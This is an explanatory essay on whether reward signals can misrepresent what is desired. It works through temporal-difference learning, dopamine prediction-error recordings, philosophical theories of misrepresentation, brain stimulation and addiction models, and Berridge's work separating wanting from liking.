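# Can reward signals misrepresent what is desired, in brains and in artificial agents?

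## What is a reward signal, and in what ways could it be wrong?

A reward signal is a quantity that drives learning about what to pursue. In mammals, the best-studied example is the activity of dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that fire more when things go better than expected. In computing, it is a number that programmers supply to a learning program, which adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The early ideas in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies this kind of learning, came from experiments on animals, and neuroscientists have since used its mathematics to describe the brain.

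A burst of dopamine stands in for the food a hungry animal needs, and an artificial agent's numerical reward stands in for what its designer wants, such as a correct answer or a tidy room. It is hard to say whether these signals can misrepresent what is desired, partly because "reward" has several meanings and partly because a signal can lead to trouble without being false.

### Four things called reward

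When a mouse that likes cheese eats some, its brain produces a reward signal, a change that a scientist can record with an electrode. The cheese is the reward object, the thing in the world that normally sets off the signal. After enough meals, the mouse expects cheese from certain sounds and places because it has learned to estimate the reward to come. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is called value. The mouse may also feel pleasure when it eats, which is distinct from the object, the signal and the value.

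The neurophysiologist Schultz (2015) explains in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* why a reward is hard to define from the object alone. The eye has receptors for light and the skin has receptors for touch, but the body has no receptor that detects reward. Scientists therefore define a reward by its effect on behavior, as anything that makes an individual come back for more. Value is the brain's assessment of how useful the object is for survival and reproduction, rather than a property of the object, and it can be observed only through an animal's choices.

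Schultz also divides the emotional side of reward into pleasure and desire. Pleasure is the passive experience that comes from a reward, whereas desire is active and needs a prediction or representation of the thing desired. Addiction researchers call these "liking" and "wanting". Both are difficult to measure in animals, since heart rate and pupil size change with many different emotions.

Reward is different from value. In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Haas gives the example of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking. Haas also notes that a researcher designs a machine's reward to communicate what the machine should achieve. In an animal, something inside has to turn the taste of an apple into a reward, and theorists still dispute how that happens. With a machine, we can therefore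 ask the designer what the reward was for.

### The temporal-difference rule

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced psychologists and biologists to temporal-difference learning in the early 1980s. In its simplest form it consists of two lines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The agent starts in state s, such as "a tone is sounding", receives reward r, and moves to state s′. V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes sooner rewards count for more. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The prediction error δ (delta) is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old state. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error is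 added to the old estimate, and the arrow means "replace the old number with this one".

The rule lets the agent learn without waiting for the final outcome. The agent is trying to estimate the discounted sum of all future rewards, but it could check its estimates against that sum only at the end, and it would have to remember every estimate until then. If the values are correct, though, V(s) equals r + γV(s′) on average, so the agent can detect any disagreement between them after a single step. In an example Haas borrows from Sutton, if you give Saturday a 90% chance of rain on Monday and a 60% chance on Tuesday, you can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

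In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth r = 1. Suppose the sound is a tone, the learning rate is 0.5, and the trial ends with the cheese, so V(s′) is 0 and the discount factor has no effect. The mouse starts with no expectations.

| Trial | V(tone) before | δ when the cheese arrives | V(tone) after |
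|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 |

The cheese is the same every time, but the error halves on each trial because the tone already predicts more of it. If no cheese comes on the fourth trial, δ is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and V(tone) drops to 0.4375.

A prediction error also develops at the tone. Suppose γ is 1 and the tone comes at random moments, so the state just before it has a value of about 0. When the tone starts, no reward has arrived yet, but the mouse has moved from a state worth about 0 to one worth V(tone). The prediction error equals this increase in value, which is 0 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third. With training, the error moves from the cheese to the tone, and it stays there however long training lasts because nothing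 earlier predicts when the tone will come.

An artificial agent selects its actions through its policy, not through values alone. Haas defines a policy as a function from observations and history to actions. When designers cannot write a formula for what they want, they may use a reward model, which is a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. They then feed its score to the agent as the reward signal.

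### What the dopamine cells did

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this mathematics with years of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons now fired their burst at the light. The juice was fully expected by then and no longer set off a burst.

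On some trials the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The cells' firing then fell well below its resting rate, though not to zero, at exactly the time the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the moment.

The cells' responses all fit δ, which is positive when an outcome is better than expected, zero when it is as expected, and negative when it is worse. A simple juice detector would have kept firing at the juice. A detector of pleasant events might explain the burst at the light, but not a dip when nothing occurred. The dip requires an expectation of juice at a particular time. Further recordings supported this. When the experimenters gave the juice half a second early or late, the cells fired at it again, and they showed a dip at the usual time only when the juice was late.

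Schultz and colleagues also had evidence from behaviour. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. The rat learns nothing about the sound, although sound and food now occur together every time. Psychologists call this "blocking", and it is puzzling if animals learn by registering which events occur together. Learning from prediction errors would explain it, because the light already predicts the food, so there is no error for the rat to learn from when the sound is added.

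In their simulation, the model received two cues followed by a reward, and over training its error signal moved from the reward to the earlier cue. When the reward was withheld, the signal swung sharply negative at the time the reward was due. To reproduce this timing, they gave each moment after a cue its own adjustable weight, but acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do the same. The model also made a testable prediction. If a monkey is trained on one light, then a second light, then juice, and the second light is left out, the firing should dip when that light was due. Montague et al. (1996) had already applied the theory to Schultz's earlier recordings and used it to predict how people choose in a simple card game.

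This is good evidence that these cells fire in the pattern of a prediction error, but weaker evidence about how their firing affects the rest of the brain. Schultz and colleagues proposed that it both corrects predictions and influences the choice of action. Some addiction researchers hold that dopamine mainly makes cues attractive, a view Schultz considers at odds with dopamine's role in learning.

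Scientists loosely call both r, the reward received, and δ, the error, reward signals, but the recordings tie dopamine to δ, not r. A false r affects δ because r is one of the terms added to compute it. Cocaine and amphetamine, however, prolong dopamine's effect on other cells, so they might distort δ without changing r.

### Wrong, or merely unhelpful?

The philosopher Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, calls anything a representational system if its function is to indicate how things stand with something else. A fuel gauge is a very simple example. It is about the petrol in the tank, and its needle indicates how much is left. If the needle sticks at half while the tank runs dry, the gauge is still about the petrol in the tank, but its reading is false.

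Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that such signs cannot be false, because if smoke naturally means fire, there is a fire. Dretske's later work traces the possibility of error to function, since an instrument whose function is to indicate something can fail to indicate it. In a passage that Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske argues that only a system that can get things wrong has anything approximating meaning when it gets them right.

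A manufacturer gives the fuel gauge its function. For a part of an animal, philosophers in Dretske's tradition usually look to natural selection, which can leave the function unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets, which steer them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The internal compass was wrong if its function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but if its function is to indicate local magnetic north, it was right, even though following it killed the bacteria. Dretske concluded that the case does not settle which description is correct.

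Whether a reward signal is wrong depends on what its function is to indicate. Suppose a sweet substance with no nutritional value triggers a burst of dopamine. The signal is wrong if its function is to indicate nourishment, but correct if its function is to indicate sweetness.

Calling a reward signal false requires a claim about what the signal is for, in addition to the equations that describe it. Egan argues that computational theories identify a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, and that this description stays the same in any environment. On that view, a cell that adds r to γV(s′) and subtracts V(s) computes correctly whether r came from cheese or from a wire in the brain. Egan reports that Noam Chomsky would go further and exclude words like "error" and "misrepresentation" from the science of the mind altogether.

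A false representation can also be useful. A fuel gauge that always reads a little low is always wrong, but it may keep a driver from running out of fuel. Errors can also be systematic. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that objects have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour are repeatedly mistaken in the same way, though most people would still want to keep them.

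The opposite case is a signal that is true but unhelpful, and the dopamine recordings give an example. The cells gave the same kind of burst for a morsel of apple as for a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues warn that an agent with nothing else to learn from might come to approach food when it is thirsty. Such a signal can be accurate and still omit the kind of reward, which the animal needs to know.

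### Three possible faults

The simplest fault would be a reward signal that rises when the reward itself is absent. In the mouse example, an electrode could set r to 1 on every trial without any cheese. The table would be the same as before, because no term in the rule compares r with what the mouse received. After three trials, the mouse would value the tone at 0.875, even though the tone predicts no food.

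The learned value might instead overstate the reward. This happens to every mouse whose cheese supply stops, but the learning rule corrects the overestimate. If the estimate starts at 0.875, three trials without cheese or the electrode produce errors of −0.875, −0.4375 and about −0.22, and lower the estimate to about 0.11. An overestimate also tends to send the animal back to try again, which creates more chances to correct the estimate. So an overestimate that survives long experience needs a special explanation, such as something that keeps pushing the error up.

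The last possibility is that how strongly an animal wants something does not match how much it enjoys getting it. Neither line of the rule contains a term for pleasure, so an animal could in principle work hard for something it does not enjoy. It is much less clear whether this would be misrepresentation. Desires are satisfied or unsatisfied, not true or false like beliefs, so a desire that is satisfied without bringing pleasure is not obviously mistaken. It would be mistaken if wanting something includes predicting how good it will be to get it.

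## How can a brain's reward signal rise without the thing it normally tracks?

Interference can raise the reward signal at several points between an object in the world and the learning that object causes. A substance can taste like food without nourishing the animal. An electrode can excite the brain when nothing has happened outside it, and a drug can change the chemistry that carries a prediction error from cell to cell. The point of interference matters because an animal can often learn that a taste has misled it, but it does so using the same signal that electrodes and drugs disturb.

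### Tastes and shapes that mislead

An animal has to recognise a reward by features that usually come with it, such as the sweetness of sugar, which supplies energy. Hajnal, Smith and Norgren (2004), in *Oral Sucrose Stimulation Increases Accumbens Dopamine in the Rat*, separated the taste from the energy by giving rats sugar water that drained out of the stomach through a tube before the gut could absorb much of it. Dopamine still rose in the nucleus accumbens, a deep forebrain region that receives input from many dopamine neurons, and it rose more when the solution was stronger.

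Saccharin and sucralose taste sweet without providing calories, but the brain also gets information about food from the gut. *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (de Araujo et al., 2008) studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. After some experience with both sugar water and plain water, these mice came to prefer the sugar water, and the sugar raised their dopamine. Sucralose had neither effect. So a calorie-free sweetener raises the tongue's early estimate of what a food contains without raising the gut's later estimate, which is based on what actually arrived.

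Small and DiFeliceantonio (2019), in *Processed Foods and Food Reward*, argue that some modern foods also disrupt the gut's signals to the brain about the energy in food. In one experiment they discuss, volunteers drank beverages that were equally sweet but contained different amounts of a tasteless carbohydrate. A drink with moderate calories, well matched to its sweetness, produced a larger metabolic response than a drink with more calories, and people came to like the moderate drink's flavour more. The reward signal therefore no longer tracked the energy in the drink. The higher-calorie drink had less effect than its calories would warrant, which is the opposite of the error a sweetener causes.

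An experiment with hungry volunteers fits the idea of an inflated reward signal better. They bid money for snacks, and offered more for those that combined fat and carbohydrate than for equally caloric and equally liked snacks made mostly of one or the other. Few unprocessed foods are rich in both. Small and DiFeliceantonio suggest that signals from the gut about fat and carbohydrate travel along separate paths, and together produce more reward than the calories justify. These are short experiments on a few foods, so they don't establish how much everyday overeating comes from this effect.

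Animals also respond to exaggerated versions of natural objects, which biologists call supernormal stimuli. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick*, Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) found that a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip drew about a quarter more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. The chicks were responding to features such as redness, thinness and contrast, and the rod had more of these than any real bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck counted only pecks, though, and a newly hatched chick may peck without any reward signal. The rod shows how a crude detector can respond more strongly to a fake than to the real object, and the same would have to happen in a reward system that relied on taste alone.

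### Electrodes in the brain

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of its enclosure where they had passed a current through an electrode in its brain. In *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain* (1954), they gave rats a lever that switched on the current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the midline of the forebrain, spent at least three quarters of the session pressing regularly.

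Olds and Milner used two comparisons to rule out simpler explanations for the lever pressing. When they turned off the current, the same rats almost stopped, so they had not been pressing just because they were restless or liked levers. Electrodes in several other regions had little effect, and at some sites the rats avoided the lever, so the pressing depended on which part of the brain received the current.

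Later experimenters found sites with stronger effects. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that also helps to control feeding, pressed several thousand times an hour and could continue for days. In a 48-hour test, rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until exhausted, whereas rats with electrodes further forward slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and tolerated stronger shocks for stimulation than for food. When food and stimulation were both available for only a limited time each day, some rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation. The time limit matters to this result because pressing for stimulation left the rats less time to get food.

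Eating makes an animal full, so its desire for more food fades. Brain stimulation doesn't have this effect, which probably partly explains why animals keep pressing for it. The stimulation also arrives immediately, and delaying the current by even one second after a press can reduce pressing.

An electrode excites every kind of cell and fibre near its tip, so these experiments could not show which cells mattered. Recordings suggest that the most effective currents mainly excite other neurons, which then excite the dopamine cells. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, describe newer experiments in which rodents' dopamine neurons carry a light-sensitive channel, so an experimenter can use light to make only those cells fire. The animals worked at high rates to switch on the light. They also came to prefer a compartment where they had received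 brief bursts of stimulation, which resemble the natural response to an unexpected reward. Steady, slow stimulation did not produce this preference.

The rats repeated whatever brought on the stimulation, even though no food, water or mate was present. This shows that they learned from the stimulation, whether or not it was pleasant.

When a rat presses a lever to stimulate its brain, the current could act like r, the reward received, in the learning rule. The lever's value would then level off as it does for food. Or the current could add directly to δ, the prediction error, in which case learning to predict the stimulation might never cancel its effect on δ. The rat would keep pressing either way, so lever pressing alone can't distinguish the two. Theorists have worked out the difference mainly for drugs.

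### How drugs raise dopamine

Dopamine neurons store dopamine in small packets called vesicles, release it into the gap between cells, and then take much of it back up. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) explains that cocaine blocks this reuptake, so dopamine stays in the gap longer, and that amphetamine makes the vesicles release more of it. Nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts by acting on receptors for another chemical, acetylcholine. Heroin and other opioids raise dopamine indirectly. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how repeated use can also make some individuals' dopamine systems more reactive to the drug.

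Cocaine can increase the dopamine that reaches other cells while the dopamine cells themselves fire less. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine tends to reduce this firing, partly because the extra dopamine acts on receptors that restrain the cells. It is therefore not obvious that cocaine imitates the brief burst that signals a better-than-expected outcome. This uncertainty mattered when researchers tested theories of addiction.

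### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

The computational neuroscientist A. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug added dopamine that the learning rule could not predict away. His model leaves the rest of temporal-difference learning alone and changes the prediction error. In the notation used for the mouse and its cheese, and leaving out his treatment of delays, it is:

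δ = max{ r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D }

D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically. "Max" means the larger of the two values, so δ can never fall below D. If D is 0, as for food, Redish uses the ordinary rule.

Suppose a tone predicts food for one animal and a drug for another. The food has a reward of r = 1. The drug has the same ordinary reward plus a surge of D = 0.2. Everything else, including the learning rate of 0.5, is the same as in the cheese example.

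| Trial | δ for food | V(tone) after food | δ for drug | V(tone) after drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |

On the fourth drug trial, the ordinary calculation gives 1 + 0.2 − 1.05 = 0.15, which is below the floor of 0.2, so δ is 0.2. From then on, each trial adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the value of the tone, however high it already is. After 100 trials, the tone is worth 10.75 to the animal that gets the drug and about 1 to the animal that gets food.

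Because of the floor, more experience increases the overestimate instead of correcting it. Without the floor, the drug's error would reach zero when V(tone) was 1.2, and the value would stay there, as it would with a slightly larger meal.

In Redish's simulations, which used a much smaller D of 0.025, the chance of choosing the drug depended on how large the alternative reward was and how often the agent had taken the drug before, so Redish did not conclude that an addict will always choose the drug. Simulated drug use also fell when the price rose, but only about half as steeply as the use of natural rewards. This fits evidence that drug users respond to price, though less than people do with other goods. It may also explain why vouchers help some people stop using cocaine, but not everyone.

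Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated drug use. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the model behaved much as before and all the values stayed finite. Quitting is harder to account for. Once the drug stops coming, the drug term D is 0 and the ordinary rule applies, so a value of 1.75 would drop to about 0.22 in three trials, yet former users can relapse long after they quit. Redish acknowledged that simple decay of value is a poor model of how animals unlearn, even for natural rewards.

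The floor also implausibly makes the animal insensitive to punishment as early as the first dose. If that dose comes with something awful, so that r is −5, the ordinary calculation gives −4.8, but the floor replaces this with 0.2, and the animal values the drug more than before. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, object that animals become insensitive to such punishment only after long drug use.

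### Does the drug escape prediction?

Redish predicted that trained animals would have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue, as with food, and another at the drug. Experiments had already shown that in rats trained to associate a light and sound with cocaine, both the cue and the cocaine raised dopamine. Aragona and colleagues (2009) later found the cue's surge in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug's in its shell. The prediction was right about the two surges, but the model has only one δ, so it does not explain why they occur in different places.

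A test of the model's prediction about value went against it. According to Redish's later review, Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and lowered the dose on the other. In the model, a smaller dose still produces a positive error, so the remaining lever should have kept gaining value. The results fit better with the idea that the rats had learned how much cocaine to expect, or were trying to keep the amount in their bodies steady.

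The most direct test uses blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a second cue because the first already predicts the reward. If cocaine always produces a positive δ, which drives learning, the animal should learn about the second cue too. This reasoning is sound, because an artificial dopamine surge can undo blocking. Keiflin and Janak describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues (2013), who taught rats that a sound predicted sugar and then added a light. They used the light-sensitive channel to make the rats' dopamine neurons fire just as the expected sugar arrived. When the added light later came on alone, these rats went to the sugar dispenser, which showed that they had learned about it. Rats that got the same stimulation between trials responded little to the light. This is much stronger evidence than recordings alone that a dopamine burst can act as a teaching signal.

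In *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested rats that gave themselves cocaine and found that an established cue still blocked learning about a new one. Keramati and Gutkin note that critics used this result as a major argument against Redish's model.

Jaffe and colleagues thought cocaine might be the wrong drug for the test, because it reduces the firing of dopamine cells, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They gave 134 male rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats received the reward together with a first cue, while others received the two at different times. For the next four days, every rat received the reward with a second cue. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue or one that did nothing. A rat indifferent to the cue would press each about half the time.

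Among rats given food, those with no earlier predictor made 69% of their presses on the cue's lever and those with one made 59%, which is the usual blocking effect. Among rats given nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, with no sign of blocking, but neither was reliably above the 50% expected by chance. If rats learn little about the cue even when nothing blocks it, the experiment can hardly show that blocking is absent. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

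Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats' presses for the cue dropped from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not significant. In the eight comparable food rats, the drop from 92% to 66% was significant. Because the researchers picked these rats for extreme scores on the first cue, some drop was likely in both groups. Drops of 17 and 26 points in such small groups are also not clearly different.

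Redish's review is more positive about this experiment, saying that most of the nicotine rats showed normal blocking and the strongest responders did not, as the model predicted. The published figures don't establish either claim. His broader point is still reasonable. Most animals and people who take drugs don't become addicted, so an average over all of them could hide a runaway process in a few. Testing this would require identifying the vulnerable animals beforehand and including enough of them.

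Other theorists changed Redish's model so that blocking would occur. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a threshold that rises with long drug use, so rewards must be larger to count as better than usual. Keramati and Gutkin removed the floor and divided decisions into levels, from an abstract plan such as "get the drug" down to individual movements. Each level learns partly from the one above it, and the drug adds D at every step down. With a D of 0.2, each level's value would settle 0.2 higher than that of the level above, so a movement four levels below the plan would be overvalued by 0.8 more than the plan. Value stops growing at every level, so blocking can occur after long training. A severe punishment could also make the plan's value negative while the habit's value stayed positive, much as some addicts seek a drug they judge to be bad for them. Keramati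 and Gutkin's model explains more of the evidence than Redish's does, but they already knew many of those findings when they built it, and their support for it comes from simulations.

Rats' choices also count against the idea that a drug's value outgrows that of everything else. Redish describes experiments in which each further dose requires more lever presses, first one, then two, four and eight. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin in this arrangement. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, the rats reliably chose saccharin. Redish's explanation is that the two tests draw on different decision systems, probably habit in the first and planning in the second, which value cocaine differently. A minority of rats choose cocaine even when saccharin is available, but nobody knows whether those rats would fail to show blocking.

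### Misled signals and bypassed objects

Saccharin misleads the reward system about a real object, the substance on the tongue, because taste receptors respond to it as they would to sugar. The rod that gull chicks peck at works similarly through the eyes. Whether the resulting signal is false depends on its function, but in both cases there is a clear object it could be wrong about.

Olds and Milner's electrodes triggered the burst without food or an imitation of food, while the rat's senses accurately registered a box with a lever in it. Cocaine and amphetamine also bypass the natural reward, but chemically. Heroin belongs in the same group. It fits receptors meant for the body's own opioids, much as saccharin fits receptors for sugar, but the opioid receptors are inside the nervous system, where heroin can act on them without any food or other natural reward. Processed foods belong with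 saccharin, since the gut is responding to real nutrients, even if the response is out of proportion to them.

An animal can correct a misleading taste if it gets better information from elsewhere, as mice do when the gut distinguishes sugar from sucralose. Stimulating dopamine cells directly can disable this kind of correction. In a follow-up that Keiflin and Janak describe, Steinberg and colleagues stopped giving trained rats the sugar they expected. Normally, the dopamine cells would pause when the sugar didn't arrive, and the rats would learn to stop coming for it. When the experimenters made the cells fire at the time the sugar was due, the rats were slower to stop coming.

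## Can an animal or a person want what they do not like?

The psychologist Kent Berridge found that drugs that block dopamine did not change rats' apparent enjoyment of sugar. Until then, he had accepted the dominant theory of the 1980s, that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. On that theory, a rat that worked hard for a reward must have enjoyed it, so there was little reason to measure wanting and liking separately. Many later experiments have also separated wanting from liking. Most of the rat experiments come from Berridge's own laboratory at the University of Michigan, so independent replication would be valuable.

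### Measuring liking and wanting

A human infant licks its lips at something sweet and gapes at something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) describes how experimenters use these reactions to measure liking. They run a sugar solution into a rat's mouth through a small tube, film the rat, and score the video frame by frame. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, while gapes, headshakes and chin rubs count as disgust. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the sugar, so it can show liking even if it doesn't want the sugar enough to seek it out.

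Wanting shows in what an animal does to get a reward, such as how much it eats, how hard it works, or whether it climbs over an obstacle. It also shows in how the animal responds to cues. A rat that has learned to associate a metal lever with sugar will often approach the lever and nibble it, although this achieves nothing. An animal may also work just to hear a sound it associates with a reward. Neuroscientists call this motivational pull incentive salience. Berridge writes "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to distinguish them from conscious desire and conscious pleasure.

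A rat's facial reactions to a taste can change while the taste stays the same. Rats that have learned an aversion to a sweet taste gape at it, and rats that are short of salt lick their lips at salty water that used to disgust them. So the reactions are more than a reflex to sweetness, because they track how good or bad the taste currently is for the animal. They don't show that the rat consciously enjoys anything. The test also works only for tastes, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a rat likes cocaine or an electric current in its brain.

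### Removing and adding dopamine

Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in rats' brains. Some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the nearby dorsal striatum, according to the pair's thirty-year review. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed as much liking as healthy rats when sugar solution flowed into their mouths.

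The damaged rats' liking could still go up and down, so they were not just producing a fixed response to sugar. When the experimenters trained them to associate a sweet taste with something unpleasant, the rats began to gape at it. When the experimenters gave them a drug that makes food more palatable without acting through dopamine, their liking reactions to another sweet taste increased.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience, not for pleasure or learning about rewards. The evidence that it is not responsible for pleasure is strong. The claim about learning is harder to accept, because experiments on blocking showed that bursts of dopamine can make rats learn about a light they would otherwise ignore. The two findings are compatible if a dopamine burst is enough to produce some kinds of learning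 but the brain can learn to dislike a taste without one.

The opposite experiment also separated wanting from liking. When experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats pursued and ate more food but did not show more liking for it.

### Small regions that increase liking

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, something else must. Susana Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of a drug that activates opioid receptors at many points in the shell, or outer part, of the nucleus accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* summarises the results. In a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre near the front, the drug tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. In a similarly small "coldspot" near the back, it reduced them. Elsewhere in the part of the shell they tested, it had no effect on liking.

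The same drug, at all of these sites, made rats eat two to eight times as much food. So in the coldspot, opioid stimulation made rats eat more while reducing their pleasure reactions to sugar. This is one of the clearest cases where wanting and liking separate, because the drug and the general brain region were the same and only the exact site differed.

Murata and Berridge recently found another hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region next to the accumbens that receives information about smells. Opioid stimulation there raised liking reactions to 173% of their usual level, but stimulation a short distance to the side lowered them to 61%. To check whether the drug simply set off licking movements, they looked at the videos from just before the sugar arrived. They saw no liking reactions, which suggests that the drug changed the response to the sugar.

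A region that can increase pleasure may not be necessary for ordinary pleasure. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) reports that rats liked sugar more after anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical made by the brain, was injected into the accumbens hotspot. Blocking opioid receptors there prevented this increase. But blocking them without giving anandamide left ordinary liking unchanged, so rats can apparently enjoy sugar without opioid activity in the hotspot.

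### The rats that had only known disgusting salt

Wanting can also change without new learning. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how attractive a cue is depends on the body's current state. A hungry person finds the smell of food more attractive than a full person does, but may have learned from past meals how good food is when hungry. A better test would put an animal in a bodily state it has never experienced.

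Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used salt deficiency, which laboratory rats never normally experience. Twelve rats learned that when one lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would enter their mouths. The water disgusted them. A second lever signalled sugar and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

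The experimenters then injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that made them crave salt. The next day, they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the meaningless lever did not change, so the injections had not just made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

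The rats wanted salty water they had never liked, but they liked it once they tasted it again. More than 80% of them made liking faces at the salt lever, and when the salty water came, their liking reactions were 40 times as frequent as before. The experiment therefore separates wanting from remembered liking, but not from present liking. Dopamine cells show a similar reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that these cells fire below their resting rate when rats taste salt in normal conditions, but in salt-deprived rats they respond to salt even more strongly than they previously did to sugar.

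### Rescaling a learned value

In the temporal-difference rule, an animal that knows a cue well gives it the value r + γV(s′), which is the reward that goes with the cue plus the discounted value of what follows. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues add a number κ (kappa) that stands for the current state of the body and brain. They give two versions of the cue's pull, written here as W:

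W(s) = κr + γV(s′)

W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

The first version applies when a state makes a good thing more or less attractive, and the second when a state can turn a bad thing into a good one. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and W equals the learned value V. Hunger or a drug can raise κ above 1, and fullness can lower it below 1, but V does not change. Each kind of reward has its own κ, so a need for salt changes how attractive the salt lever is without affecting the sugar lever.

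Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a cue for disgusting salt. After ten steps of learning, the cue has a value of about −1.25. If salt deprivation then raises κ to 5, the second version adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, which brings the value to 0.36 and makes the cue attractive at once. The first version would multiply −1.25 by 5 to give −6.25, making the cue even more repulsive.

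A purely learned value can't change sign this way. When the salt lever first appears on the test day, its learned value is still −1.25. No salt follows, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction error of +1.25 raises the value to about −0.63. The next presentation raises it to about −0.31. The value approaches zero but never becomes positive, because the rat has not yet tasted the salt and found it good.

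The salt result counts strongly against the idea that a cue's pull is just its learned value, but it doesn't establish the κ formula. Nobody measures κ separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the modellers choose between the formula's two versions according to whether the reward changes from bad to good. Other models can also account for the salt result. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes the usefulness of a food depend on the animal's physiological state.

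*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) suggests a broader explanation, in which the rat remembers that the lever predicts an intense salty taste, and not only how bad it was. When the lever appears, the brain evaluates the remembered taste according to the rat's current needs. This resembles planning, but a planner would normally use how good the outcome was in the past, and these rats had only bad memories of salt. In some earlier experiments, rats that needed salt for the first time did not work for it until they had tasted it again. The quick change may therefore depend on a cue that the animal can find attractive in itself.

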